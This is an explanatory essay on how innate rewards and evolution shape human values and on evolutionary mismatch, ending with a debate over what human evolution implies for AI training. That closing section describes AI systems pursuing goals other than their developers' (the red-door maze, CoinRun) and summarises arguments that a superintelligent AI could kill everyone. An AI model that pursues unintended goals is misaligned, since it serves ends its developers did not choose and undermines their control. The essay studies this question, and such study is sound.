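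Some research on toddlers fits the rule less well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, 18-month-old children will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. Some evidence suggests that rewarding them for this makes them less inclined to help. Under the rule, an extra reward should never lower the value of helping. Perhaps the children came to see helping as something to do for a prize, a change that a single number for the value of helping can't represent.

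### How genes could reward a friend's happiness

The rule assumes innate rewards but doesn't explain where they come from. It is fairly easy to see how genes could make sugar rewarding, because the tongue has receptors for it, but much harder to see how they could do the same for the thought that a friend is pleased.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, proposed an explanation of how reward signals could give rise to human values in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He hopes it will help people build AI that cares about human welfare, and he is among those who compare AI training more with human learning than with evolution. He divides the brain into two parts. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few other areas contain circuits that genes specify in detail, including the innate drives that produce reward. The cortex, the striatum and some other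 areas start out more or less blank and learn from experience.

A person's knowledge of friends, exams or insults is in the part of the brain that learns, and this knowledge has no labels that the innate circuits could read. The pattern of activity that means "my friend is pleased" differs between brains, so genes can't specify in advance which pattern to reward. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and his solution has four parts.

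1. Innate circuits detect other people crudely, from faces, voices and ways of walking. When one of these detectors responds, it switches on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person".
2. Other circuits learn to predict innate reactions from whatever the cortex is doing. After enough meetings with a friend, the mere thought of her switches on the same signal.
3. Innate circuits also control attention, so that the predictors learn the right associations. If a spider runs past while someone is daydreaming about a pop star, attention jumps to the spider, and the person learns to fear spiders and not pop stars.
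4. When the signal for thinking of a person comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Any idea of a feeling that is active at that moment is therefore probably about the other person.

Suppose a woman hears that her friend has passed a driving test. One of the woman's predictors has learned from her own life which activity in her cortex goes with being pleased. Thinking of her friend's news produces similar activity while the signal for thinking of a person is on. An innate circuit can combine the two and treat them as a sign that this person is pleased, even though no gene contains information about driving tests.

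Whether that is good news depends on two more signals. One tracks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and the other tracks how much is at stake in dealing with them. Byrnes gives no equation, but the idea is roughly that

reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

If friendliness is 1, importance is 2 and the friend's pleasure is 3, the woman's reward is their product, 6. If she regards the other person as an enemy, friendliness is −1 and her reward from the same news is −6. The enemy's failure would then be rewarding, so the same circuit would produce both compassion and spite.

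### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1*, a later essay, Byrnes sorts this circuit's rewards into four kinds.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval reward: it feels good when they like or admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

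The same circuit can also make people want approval. The detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or says hello, and at such moments that person is usually thinking about you. The circuit therefore often picks up people's feelings about you, and you learn to want those feelings to be good. Byrnes thinks this explains why people seek status and follow norms. It would also explain why they follow the norms of people they admire, as when a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds.

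Sympathy reward can have bad effects as well as good ones. If a friend's suffering feels bad, a person can get relief by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine, or coming to see the friend as an enemy. Sympathy reward even gives people some reason to secretly put antidepressants in an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents this, because people want others to see them as kind and don't want blame.

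The theory also addresses the problem of the widow. Byrnes agrees that desires fade if they stop predicting reward. But in his account the predictors feed into the reward system, so a thought can produce a real reward. Otherwise, someone who saw a spider could feel better by closing their eyes, and would soon learn that spiders out of sight are harmless. Similarly, imagining her husband's approval could reward the widow for as long as she thinks of him as a friend. The students of the cartoon character may also have begun to get sympathy reward once the money stopped.

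One reader objected that approval reward can keep norm enforcement going but can't start it. Suppose that nobody has ever punished anyone for lying. Punishing a liar would not then show onlookers that the punisher values honesty, so it would win no approval and nobody would have a reason to go first. Sympathy for the victims could get punishment started where a norm prevents harm, but people also punish those who merely wear the wrong clothes. (The models of punishment earlier had a similar difficulty, since a lone punisher gained nothing.)

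Byrnes replied that enforcement could grow out of ordinary quarrels. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each is making the other's evening worse, so they get angry. Everyone learns from many such quarrels that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. A girl who wants to impress an honest friend can then get angry at a liar to do it. The reader found this plausible, as long as Byrnes could explain how a quarrel turns a friend into an enemy. Byrnes says he has not worked that out in detail.

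Byrnes is much surer of some parts of the theory than of others. He calls the division of the brain into two parts, along with the innate detectors and the predictors, "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the parts on attention and reading feelings, and describes the particular social drives as speculative and "oversimplified at best". His confidence seems about right, or perhaps a little too high. Nobody has found the neurons for the friend-or-enemy signal, and Byrnes only guesses that they are in the hypothalamus. He cites an experiment in which rats freed only the trapped rats they felt friendly towards, but he admits that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

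The theory can also be adjusted too easily to fit facts that seem to count against it. If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for admiration, people with a lot of one should tend to have a lot of the other. Byrnes's impression is that they often don't. He explains this by supposing that the circuit responds mainly to eye contact in some people, and in others mainly to people who aren't looking at them. That might be true, but to test it, someone would have to measure these responses first and then use them to predict who is compassionate.

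Researchers disagree about whether social rewards are innate. *Defining Social Reward*, by Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues, reviews 384 studies of people and animals. It reports that some researchers think babies are born preferring happy faces and gentle touch, while others think babies learn to like company because other people feed and shelter them. If the second group is right about most social rewards, human genes may need to specify much less than Byrnes supposes.

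### Do people ultimately want only reward?

The claim that reward explains human values could mean at least three things:

- Rewards are among the causes of what people value.
- People ultimately want only reward, and want everything else as a means to it.
- Innate rewards and experience together fix what a person values.

The learned-empathy experiments make it hard to deny that rewards are among the causes of human values. So do the vole studies, in which a partner came to produce a stronger response in a reward region of the brain than a new acquaintance did. But people may still want things other than reward. The hugs may have taught the father to care about his daughter's smile, but he now wants her to be happy. Byrnes similarly distinguishes a reward, which is a signal in the brain, from a desire, which is for whatever the brain was thinking about when the signal arrived, such as a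 nap or world peace.

Philosophers call a desire ultimate if the person does not have it merely as a means to something else. Psychological egoists think all ultimate desires are self-interested. Hedonists, the best-known kind of egoist, think people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. A hedonist would say that the father wants his daughter to be happy only because her happiness makes him feel good.

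The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing such claims. In one experiment, students watched what they thought was live video of another student, Elaine, getting electric shocks. She was working with the researchers. Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether they would take her place. To vary empathy, Batson's team gave students a questionnaire that made Elaine's values look either very similar to their own or very different. The team also told some students that they would have to watch eight more rounds of shocks if they refused, and told others that they could leave.

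If empathy makes people help Elaine only to end their own distress, leaving should work as well as helping, but leaving is no use if empathy makes them want her to stop suffering.

| | Leaving is easy | Leaving is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, on either theory | Less help | More help |
| High empathy, if people want to end their own distress | Less help | More help |
| High empathy, if people want Elaine to stop suffering | More help | More help |

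The students who felt more empathy for Elaine tended to take her place even when they could easily leave, and similar experiments had the same result. In the one exception, Batson told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those with high empathy tended to leave if they could. They may still have cared about Elaine, since people can want someone else to be well but want to avoid severe pain more.

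A hedonist can reply that leaving the room would not have ended the students' distress, because they expected to go on thinking about Elaine. In 2009 Stocks and colleagues tested this by also varying how easily people thought they could forget the victim. People who felt more empathy still helped more, even when they expected to forget.

Fear of criticism doesn't explain the results either. Batson's team had students read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet and then gave them a chance to befriend her. Those with more empathy for Janet offered more of their time, even when they believed nobody would know if they refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that religious students may have thought God would know. Comparing believers with atheists would help test that.

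Most of these experiments were small. A study of 680 people in 2018 confirmed that empathy is associated with helping, but that link was not in dispute. The experiments also leave other explanations open. Some students may have helped because they wanted to follow a norm, which is neither egoism nor concern for Elaine. Others may have helped without any ultimate desire. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, suggest that empathy can trigger an automatic urge to help. They cite experiments in which people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma with someone they felt empathy for, even though that person had already refused to cooperate. Neither explanation supports hedonism, because neither involves helping in order to feel good.

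The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson thought that experiments like Batson's could not settle the matter but that an evolutionary argument could. They asked which motives would make parents care for their children most reliably. Suppose that a mother notices danger to her child 95% of the time. If she wants the child to be safe, she acts whenever she notices. If she wants only to feel good, she must also feel distress at the danger and believe that helping is the best way to end that distress. If the distress and the belief each follow 95% of the time, she acts in only 86% of cases. Selection should therefore favour parents who want their children to be safe for the children's own sake.

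The argument, which the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised in 2007, is suggestive but has a gap. Selection could instead have made the mother's distress, and her belief that helping would relieve it, completely reliable, and she would then do just as well. Learning from reward is also so old that even sea slugs do it, so it might have been easier for evolution to adjust what distresses parents than to produce a new kind of desire. Batson's experiments are better evidence against hedonism, because they compare what people with different motives would do.

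Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz raise a different worry, that a desire produced by reward is not entirely altruistic even if it is ultimate. They say it has a "taint" of egoism, since the person has it only because they benefited from it. They still count it as altruism, though of a "non-classical" kind. The taint does not seem to matter much. A man who learned to love his stepson because the boy made him laugh may now want what is best for the boy even when the boy isn't making him laugh.

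### Culture and reflection

If "experience" includes every custom and argument a person has met, the claim that rewards and experience determine a person's values means little more than that values come from genes and environment. The claim is more interesting if "experience" means only a history of rewards, because culture and reasoning could then shape values only through reward.

Culture may well shape people's values through reward. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, argue that people can pick up empathy by watching others, through a kind of reward learning. Approval reward would have a similar effect. A boy would enjoy wearing baggy jeans if his friends admired them, and would enjoy being honest if they admired honesty. Byrnes thinks approval also affects which desires people endorse. Someone whose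 friends admire the outdoors, for example, may see their own wish to read in bed as laziness.

But approval reward doesn't determine what the friends admire. To explain why one society values honour and another thrift, we have to look at their history. Some researchers also think that people have an innate tendency to absorb the norms around them and follow them as ends in themselves. This would be a rival to Byrnes's theory, because people would follow norms even if doing so had never won them approval. One way to test this would be to find people who care very little about approval and see whether they still pick up norms. Checking whether people follow norms when nobody is watching wouldn't settle the matter, since they may be imagining approval.

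In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William FitzPatrick argues that people reach some of their values by reasoning. If a woman believes that there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000 because she has seen a proof, the proof explains her belief without any evolved instinct about primes. He suggests that moral beliefs can be explained in the same way. Some people conclude that they should make themselves poor to help distant strangers, or that nobody should have children, and it is hard to see how an evolved bias would lead them to these views. A person who learns that evolution has made people favour their own group can also decide to be fairer as a result.

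The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that such reasoning is rare. He thought most people have a gut reaction first and then invent reasons for it. In one study he cites, people condemned cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and their feelings predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. FitzPatrick replies that they may simply have thought it disrespectful, which is a reason. A quick reaction can also come from earlier thought, as when a chess master sees the right move before being able to explain it. FitzPatrick accepts that people sometimes rationalise. For instance, the arguments against interracial marriage were bad, and prejudice easily explains why people made them. Haidt accepts that some people, such as philosophers, reason their way to moral views, so the two disagree mostly about how often this happens.

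McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, makes a deeper objection. Nobody can start to think about whether an action is wrong without already having some idea of what makes actions wrong, and McKay argues that these first ideas came from evolution. People can correct some of their intuitions using others, but this only moves them some distance from their evolved starting point. He compares them to a scientist with only a batch of bad data, who can't get good results from it however carefully he thinks.

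McKay asks whether evolved starting points undermine moral knowledge, which is a separate question from what causes people's values. He and FitzPatrick disagree less about causes than they appear to. Suppose two sisters both start out feeling that their own children's pain matters. One reads an argument that pain hurts a child far away just as much, and starts giving a tenth of her income to charity. Even if her starting point is entirely evolved, the argument caused the difference between her and her sister.

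Byrnes could accept this and add that the argument moved her because its conclusion felt good, mostly through sympathy and approval reward, as he thinks happens in moral reasoning generally. The hard case for him is someone who reasons her way to a view that all her friends despise. He can say that she wants the approval of people she admires more, perhaps authors she has never met. But unless he can predict whose approval she will want, her case neither supports nor refutes his theory.

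## Evolved motives in conditions that selection never met

People want things like food, sex, company and the welfare of those they love. Among their ancestors, these wants tended to lead to more descendants, but nobody is born wanting to leave as many descendants as possible.

Selection favoured responses to cues that used to go with higher fitness, such as sweetness, because it could hardly have worked by making people want fitness itself. To pursue fitness, an animal would have to know which of its actions raise it. Fitness also could not train behaviour as a reward signal does. A girl who eats a ripe fig tastes the sugar at once, but any effect on the number of her grandchildren would take decades to appear, and she could never trace it to the fig.

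Selection can favor responding to an imperfect cue. Suppose that each feed reduces a bird's fitness by 1 unit, but also adds 5 units if the chick is its own. Feeding any chick that gapes in the nest then raises the bird's fitness on average as long as the chance that the chick is its own is above 1/5. At 95%, the bird gains an average of 3.75 units per feed. If cuckoos arrive and the chance drops to 10%, it loses 0.5 units per feed, but it goes on feeding because it responds to the gape without calculating the odds, and only many generations of selection could change that response.

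Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* defines it as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect for which it was selected, or makes it worse at doing so. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, distinguish three forms:

- A cue becomes stronger or weaker than it used to be. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, which are bigger and glossier than females.
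- Something new replaces the cue. Moths that once flew by moonlight circle street lamps.
- The cue and the response are normal, but the result is bad. Migrating thrushes follow their usual flight behaviour into glass buildings.

A mismatch is bad for fitness, but it isn't necessarily bad for the person. For example, a couple who use contraception because they don't want a baby get what they want.

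### Gull chicks and red rods

Herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip. When chicks peck at the patch, the parent regurgitates food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with patches of different colours to find out what triggered the pecking.

*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) explains that Tinbergen's chicks pecked most at a black patch, though textbooks often report that they preferred red. Tinbergen had shown them the red model more often than the others. He later decided that this had distorted the result and adjusted his figures, but he never ran the corrected experiment. Ten Cate and colleagues ran it, showing every model equally often, and found that chicks did prefer red. They also confirmed that chicks lose interest in a model they see too often.

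Tinbergen and a colleague then found that chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a parent's bill. Biologists call such an exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* mentions another classic case, in which adult birds prefer to sit on a gigantic cube-shaped "egg".

The rod works because selection acted only on the chicks' responses to the bills they met. No nest contained striped rods, so a chick that pecked harder at anything thinner and redder would have fed just as well as one that recognised gull bills exactly, and selection would not have favoured exact recognition.

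This explains why some exaggerated object might draw a stronger response than the real one, but not which object will. Tinbergen thought the rod resembled a parent's bill as a crouching chick first sees it. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) tested this in a related species and found little support for it. The chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped, so the rod may look like a good meal. But Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is just a by-product of how their nervous systems work. Experience also very quickly changed what the chicks pecked at.

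Exaggerating a signal can even backfire. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that, contrary to the hypothesis, recordings of begging cuckoo chicks did not make barn swallows bring more food, and the males brought less.

### Contraception and falling birth rates

Contraception is the standard human example of mismatch, and it also comes up in arguments about AI. Sex used to lead to babies, so selection could favour a desire for sex without also producing a strong desire for a large family. With contraception, people can satisfy the desire for sex without having children.

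In much of the world, evolved motives no longer lead people to have enough children to replace themselves, which takes about 2.1 births per woman. According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), the world average fell from around 5 in the 1960s to 2.2 in 2024, and more than two-thirds of people live in countries below 2.1. The UN expects the world average to reach 2.1 in 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it probably reached that level in 2026, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

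U.S. births fell by 1% in 2025, to 3,606,400, according to CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026). To Vima cites a Wall Street Journal estimate of 1.57 births per woman. South Korea's fertility rate rose by 0.05, but only to 0.8 births per woman, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). If the rate stayed at 0.8 and nobody migrated, each generation would be about 38% as large as the one before, and the grandchildren's generation would be about 15% as large as their grandparents'.

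Modern contraceptives can't fully explain the decline in fertility. In most of Europe it began in the late 19th century, long before the pill, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) points out that withdrawal was critical in many countries. Couples could have practised withdrawal at any time in human history, so the number of children they wanted, or thought they could afford, must have changed.

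One evolutionary explanation is that parents respond to how well each child is likely to do. Suppose a couple have 12 units of time and money. If a child needs 2 units to compete with the neighbours' children, they can raise six. If schooling increases this to 6 units, they can raise two. In the past, having fewer children might have led to more grandchildren. To produce as many grandchildren today, each of the two children would need to have three times as many children as each of the six would have had, and Colleran finds no evidence that small families ever catch up in this way.

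A second explanation concerns status. In most earlier societies, people with higher status had more surviving children. Now people compete for good jobs during the years when they could have children. Those who succeed have often had few children, and others notice and copy them. In one model that Colleran describes, contact between groups spreads the preference for small families to people with less and less education. This fits Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's finding that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated among poorer and less educated women. They, however, think that none of the usual mechanisms explains the pattern.

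Evolutionary theory did not predict that fertility would fall as living standards rose. Animals generally have more young when food is plentiful, so the decline seems puzzling, as *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* notes. Biologists produced their explanations afterwards, and Colleran lists a dozen, many of which predict the same behaviour in individuals. She says there is almost no theoretical work behind the simple mismatch account.

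At least one testable forecast comes from a model by Kolk and colleagues. If children mostly take after their parents in how many children they want, large families eventually take over again. Low fertility lasts only if new ways of life keep drawing children away from their parents' preferences. Testing this will take generations, so a one-year rise in South Korea's fertility is not evidence for or against it.

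Birth rates also don't simply reflect what people want. A United Nations survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, described in Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, found that nearly one in five expected to have fewer children than they wanted. Most thought two or three was ideal.

### Adopted children and pets

People who adopt an unrelated child respond to a small, dependent person whom they feed and comfort every day. For most of human history, such a child was usually a relative. Raising an unrelated child does not pass on the adopters' genes, although many adopters could not have had children anyway and so lose little fitness.

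Hamilton's rule predicts that people will mostly adopt relatives. Joan Silk, one of the baboon researchers, found in 1980 that this was true in Pacific island societies where adoption is common. In 2007 the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared American families with young children and found that adoptive couples invested at least as much in their children as biological parents did, although a simple reading of the rule suggests that parents will do less for an unrelated child. Adoption agencies select parents carefully, which may explain some of the result.

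The cue better explains why adopters come to love the child than why they adopt. Many couples spend years on paperwork before they meet any child. They are acting on an idea of being parents that comes partly from their culture.

Pets are a better example of a successful prediction. In 1943 Konrad Lorenz proposed that large eyes, round cheeks and a big head make adults feel tender because human babies have these features. If so, people should also find animals with them appealing, and later experiments with altered photographs of dogs and cats found that they do. People give kittens food and care that might have gone to a child.

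Lorenz's idea does not predict who will keep pets or explain why some people dote on tortoises. Many societies have kept dogs for hunting or guarding without showing them much affection. Where dogs did useful work, fondness for them may have raised their owners' fitness, in which case it was not originally a mismatch.

### Chatbot companions

A chatbot companion offers some of the cues of friendship in concentrated form. It replies at once, remembers what the user told it and never seems bored. But it can't bring soup when the user is ill or take their side in a fight, the kinds of help that probably made friends worth having.

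In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people would treat computers socially because human brains evolved when only people behaved socially. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating, as if to spare its feelings.

Newer studies show that the cues can relieve loneliness. In experiments that Julian De Freitas and his colleagues published in 2025, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard seemed to be an important reason. If loneliness evolved to drive people back to company, as Cacioppo thought, a chatbot could relieve the feeling without providing human company.

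In a four-week trial reported in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT. Those who used it most each day tended to end up lonelier and to socialise less. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so lonely people may have used it more. The evolutionary account predicted that people would respond to chatbots as if they were company. It did not predict whether people would then see less of their friends, and either result would be easy to explain afterwards.

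### Strangers, foreigners and animals

The widening of moral concern is harder to predict than any of these. Over the past few centuries, many people have come to believe that slavery is wrong everywhere, that foreigners' suffering matters as much as their neighbours', and that cruelty to animals is seriously wrong. In models of cooperation among non-relatives, selection mostly favours kindness to partners and one's own group. Human genes have changed very little since 1700, so evolved motives alone can't explain why attitudes to slavery have changed so much.

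The philosopher Peter Singer gave one explanation in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He accepts that concern for others began with relatives, partners and the group. But people who live together have to justify what they do with reasons others could accept, and "because it is good for me" persuades nobody else. So they have to count their own interests no more than those of anyone else in the group. They can then ask why the group's interests should count more than those of outsiders. If everyone's interests count because everyone can suffer, the same reason applies to animals. Singer argues that each step follows from the last, whether or not it helps the reasoner's genes.

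Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a different explanation, which William FitzPatrick describes in Nautilus' *Are We Cut Out for Universal Morality?* They think selection made people tribal when outsiders seem to threaten the group, especially in competition for scarce resources, but capable of much more inclusive feeling when signs of threat are absent. They also think people can reason about their norms and revise them, but unlike Singer, they hold that such reasoning flourishes only where people feel safe.

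Suppose a rich country suffers several years of food shortages while large numbers of refugees arrive. If Singer is right, people who had accepted the argument for equal concern should mostly still accept it. They might give less, because they have less, but they would still think that refugees' suffering counts as much as their own. If Buchanan and Powell are right, the belief itself should weaken, and arguments that once seemed convincing should start to seem naive. The same should happen if a politician merely persuades people that there is a shortage. Researchers could test this by following the same people through a crisis and asking separately what they believe and what they give.

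Yong and colleagues provide some support for Buchanan and Powell. They cite research in which people were less tolerant of those they associated with places where disease is common, and they say that people who feel insecure often put local survival ahead of wider cooperation. The theory fits less well with Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807, during a war with Napoleon. Buchanan and Powell could fairly answer that enslaved Africans were not the threat, but answers of this kind make the theory hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which threats matter. Hardship doesn't always divide monkeys either. The macaques of Cayo Santiago became more tolerant after the hurricane.

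Both theories have trouble explaining how people treat farm animals. People in rich countries are safer than almost anyone in history, and Singer's arguments about animals have been in print since 1975, but most of them still eat meat from factory farms. Singer could reply that people reason slowly when the conclusion is inconvenient. That may be true, but then his account predicts only that concern will widen if people keep reasoning, not when it will.

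### One motive, several extensions

A parent might follow any of four rules: care for the children they gave birth to or fathered, for any child they raise, for anything small and helpless, or for anyone who suffers. In a small band of hunter-gatherers, all four would often have led to the same behaviour, so selection could rarely favour one over the others. The fact that parental care is an adaptation is therefore not enough to determine which rule a particular parent follows. The rules lead to different behaviour where people can adopt strangers' children, keep kittens and see photographs of distant famines.

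The gull chicks presented a simpler form of this problem, which a biologist could solve by showing them more rods. With people, the answer also depends on how they learned the motive, what their culture taught them and what they endorse when they think about it. Two brothers could have identical evolved motives, enjoy bacon equally and feel equally sorry for a frightened pig. One grew up on a farm and sees no conflict. The other decides that the pig's fear matters more than his enjoyment of bacon and gives up meat, though he still likes the smell.

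Evolution still narrows the range of likely responses to new conditions. Before chatbots or spreadsheets existed, someone could reasonably have predicted that more people would grow attached to a talking chatbot than to a spreadsheet. Predicting how many of those people would later marry, have children or give to famine relief would have required much more information.

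## The dispute over what human evolution implies for AI training

Some AI researchers see a warning in the fact that people's evolved motives no longer reliably promote reproductive fitness. They think the way companies train AI systems could cause a similar failure.

Developers don't write out an AI system's behaviour line by line. They choose a numerical measure of how well it is doing, such as how accurately it predicts the next word of a text or how highly people rate its answers. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts billions of numbers inside the system, its parameters, a little at a time in whichever direction improves the score. The argument compares this procedure with natural selection:

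1. Natural selection shaped human brains according to their effects on fitness.
2. People came to want other things, such as sweet food and sex, that used to go with fitness. In new conditions they pursue these things even when doing so lowers their fitness.
3. Training shapes an AI system according to a measure that its developers choose.
4. So the system may come to pursue something other than what its developers trained it for, and the difference may show only in new conditions.

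### From a footnote to a book

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, argued in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that humans want more than to reproduce. A creature that wanted only to reproduce would still eat, because it would know that starving creatures have no offspring, but it would not invent condoms or cookies.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what this might mean for AI. It distinguishes what a system is for from what it pursues. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in, but it pursues nothing. Other systems pursue goals by searching through possible plans for the ones that do best by an internal standard. Training rewards only what such a system does, so developers can't set that standard directly.

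In one of their examples, a program learns to find its way through mazes and gets 1 point for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. A program that heads for doors and a program that heads for anything red would earn the same points. If the developers then built a maze with blue doors and some red boxes, the second program would go to the boxes.

Hubinger and colleagues also think that a wrong goal may be easier to learn than the right one, just as it was easier for our ancestors to pursue sweetness than fitness. But they use evolution mainly as an illustration. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and admit that it would not survive intense scrutiny.

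The analogy is more prominent in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *IABIED Book Review* (2026) retells their story of two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects people to care only about fitness, and therefore to eat only nourishing food and have sex only to have children. The other expects them to like tasty food and love their families for their own sake. The second alien is right, and people even invent sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

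An AI's goals could differ from its developers' goals without the difference being fatal. The book's stronger claim, that the difference would be fatal, depends on further premises, including that some problems will appear only after an AI has thought for a long time or started to build other AIs. The objections to the analogy are mostly about whether human evolution supports even the weaker claim that the goals would differ.

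### Did selection have a target?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala calls the first step of the argument technically incorrect. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 36 pale ones, 48 of middling colour and 16 dark ones. He lets all the pale moths breed, but only 36 of the middling ones and 8 of the dark ones. In the next generation, the frequency of the gene variant for paleness rises from 60% to 67.5%. This variant has the higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, and the variant's fitness only measures how strongly he did so.

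In nature, the traits that selection favours also keep changing. Dark moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, because birds had more trouble seeing them, and pale moths returned when the air got cleaner.

Sotala thinks selection favoured particular human motives, such as caring about one's children, and that people still have them. He doesn't think contraception changed this as much as the argument assumes. Foragers limited their families through infanticide and neglect, so a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. He thinks human evolution is, if anything, evidence that an AI trained consistently to do one thing would keep doing it.

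Soares agrees in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that evolution can't want anything, but he doesn't find this reassuring. Most parents would go on loving their children even if the children somehow had no genes. Hardly anyone would agree to be killed and replaced by something that spread their genes as efficiently as possible. Gradient descent can't want anything either, but developers need the system it trains to pursue the goals they intended.

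A system can keep doing what training rewarded and still not do what its designers intended. In 2022 researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program kept running to the end, as Sotala would predict, and rarely got the coin.

### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but thinks it is encouraging. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he estimates that humans have been more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if evolution had a target, it hit that target spectacularly, even though some people use condoms. He adds that if intelligence usually made species stop breeding, we might expect to find ruins of cities built by dinosaurs.

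One reader replied that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, which is not the same as making a species numerous. For instance, vervets that stay quiet would replace those that give alarm calls, even if that left the group with fewer offspring. By this standard, a couple does badly if they could raise six children but choose to have one, however many other people there are.

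The reader is right about how selection works, but Cannell still has a point. Human motives diverged from reproductive fitness, yet the human population still grew enormously, so an AI with somewhat different goals from its developers' might serve them well for a long time. The human case can't show how long, especially now that most people live in countries where births are below replacement. It is also only one case, and the absence of dinosaur cities doesn't add another, since we would expect none if no dinosaur was ever intelligent enough to build one.

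### Genes build a brain that learns

The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes the more serious objection that the argument compares training with the wrong process. Selection changes genes, which set up a brain with certain innate rewards, and that brain then learns for decades. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the AI system itself.

| Process | What it changes | What guides the changes |
|---|---|---|
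| Natural selection | Genes, which build a brain that then learns | Effects on reproduction |
| A person's learning | Connections in the brain | Innate rewards and mistaken predictions |
| AI training | The system's parameters | A measure the developers choose |

Natural selection and learning within a lifetime work at very different speeds. Even if a brain changed only twice a second, it would make more than a billion changes in 20 years, while selection would adjust the genes once. Selection also can't copy what a person learned into the next generation's genes.

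Pope's first conclusion is that selection could not have made people want genetic fitness. None of our distant ancestors had the idea of it, so none could value it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. AI systems, by contrast, learn from human writing, which is full of ideas about what is good for people. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar point but adds that a system can understand an idea without acting on it.

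Pope's second conclusion is that people today learned their values in a world that already had contraception, so they are not ancient people in new surroundings. The program in the maze, by contrast, had finished its training before anyone changed the doors. This difference is real, but it doesn't remove the mismatch altogether, since a baby born today still likes sugar because sugar benefited its ancestors.

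How much this objection matters depends on how much of the human mind is learned. In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes says that evolution mostly designs a learning process. He contrasts this with the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think learning plays a smaller part. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, genes determine more of what adults want, and selection is closer to AI training than Pope thinks.

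Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and AI training differ, but they think the differences make kindness less likely in AI. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, one of the book's online supplements, notes that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to lying. The simplest way for genes to make people look like good friends may therefore have been to make them good friends. Gradient descent can store far more patterns, so it has less need of this shortcut.

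Another supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, suggests that empathy began when our ancestors used their own brains as models of other people's. For example, people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their own foot. An AI doesn't have a human body, and at the start of its training it has nothing like a human brain to use as a model.

These ideas are plausible, though Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the one about empathy a guess. But the more evolution differs from AI training, the less anyone can learn about AI training from the fact that humans use condoms.

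### If a person's learning is the better comparison

People don't simply pursue whatever their brains reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed their sister. So there is a gap between rewards and values in this comparison too, but it is less worrying because people tend to value the kinds of things they have found rewarding. A woman who grew up loving her dog, for example, would be unlikely to rid the world of dogs if she became immensely powerful.

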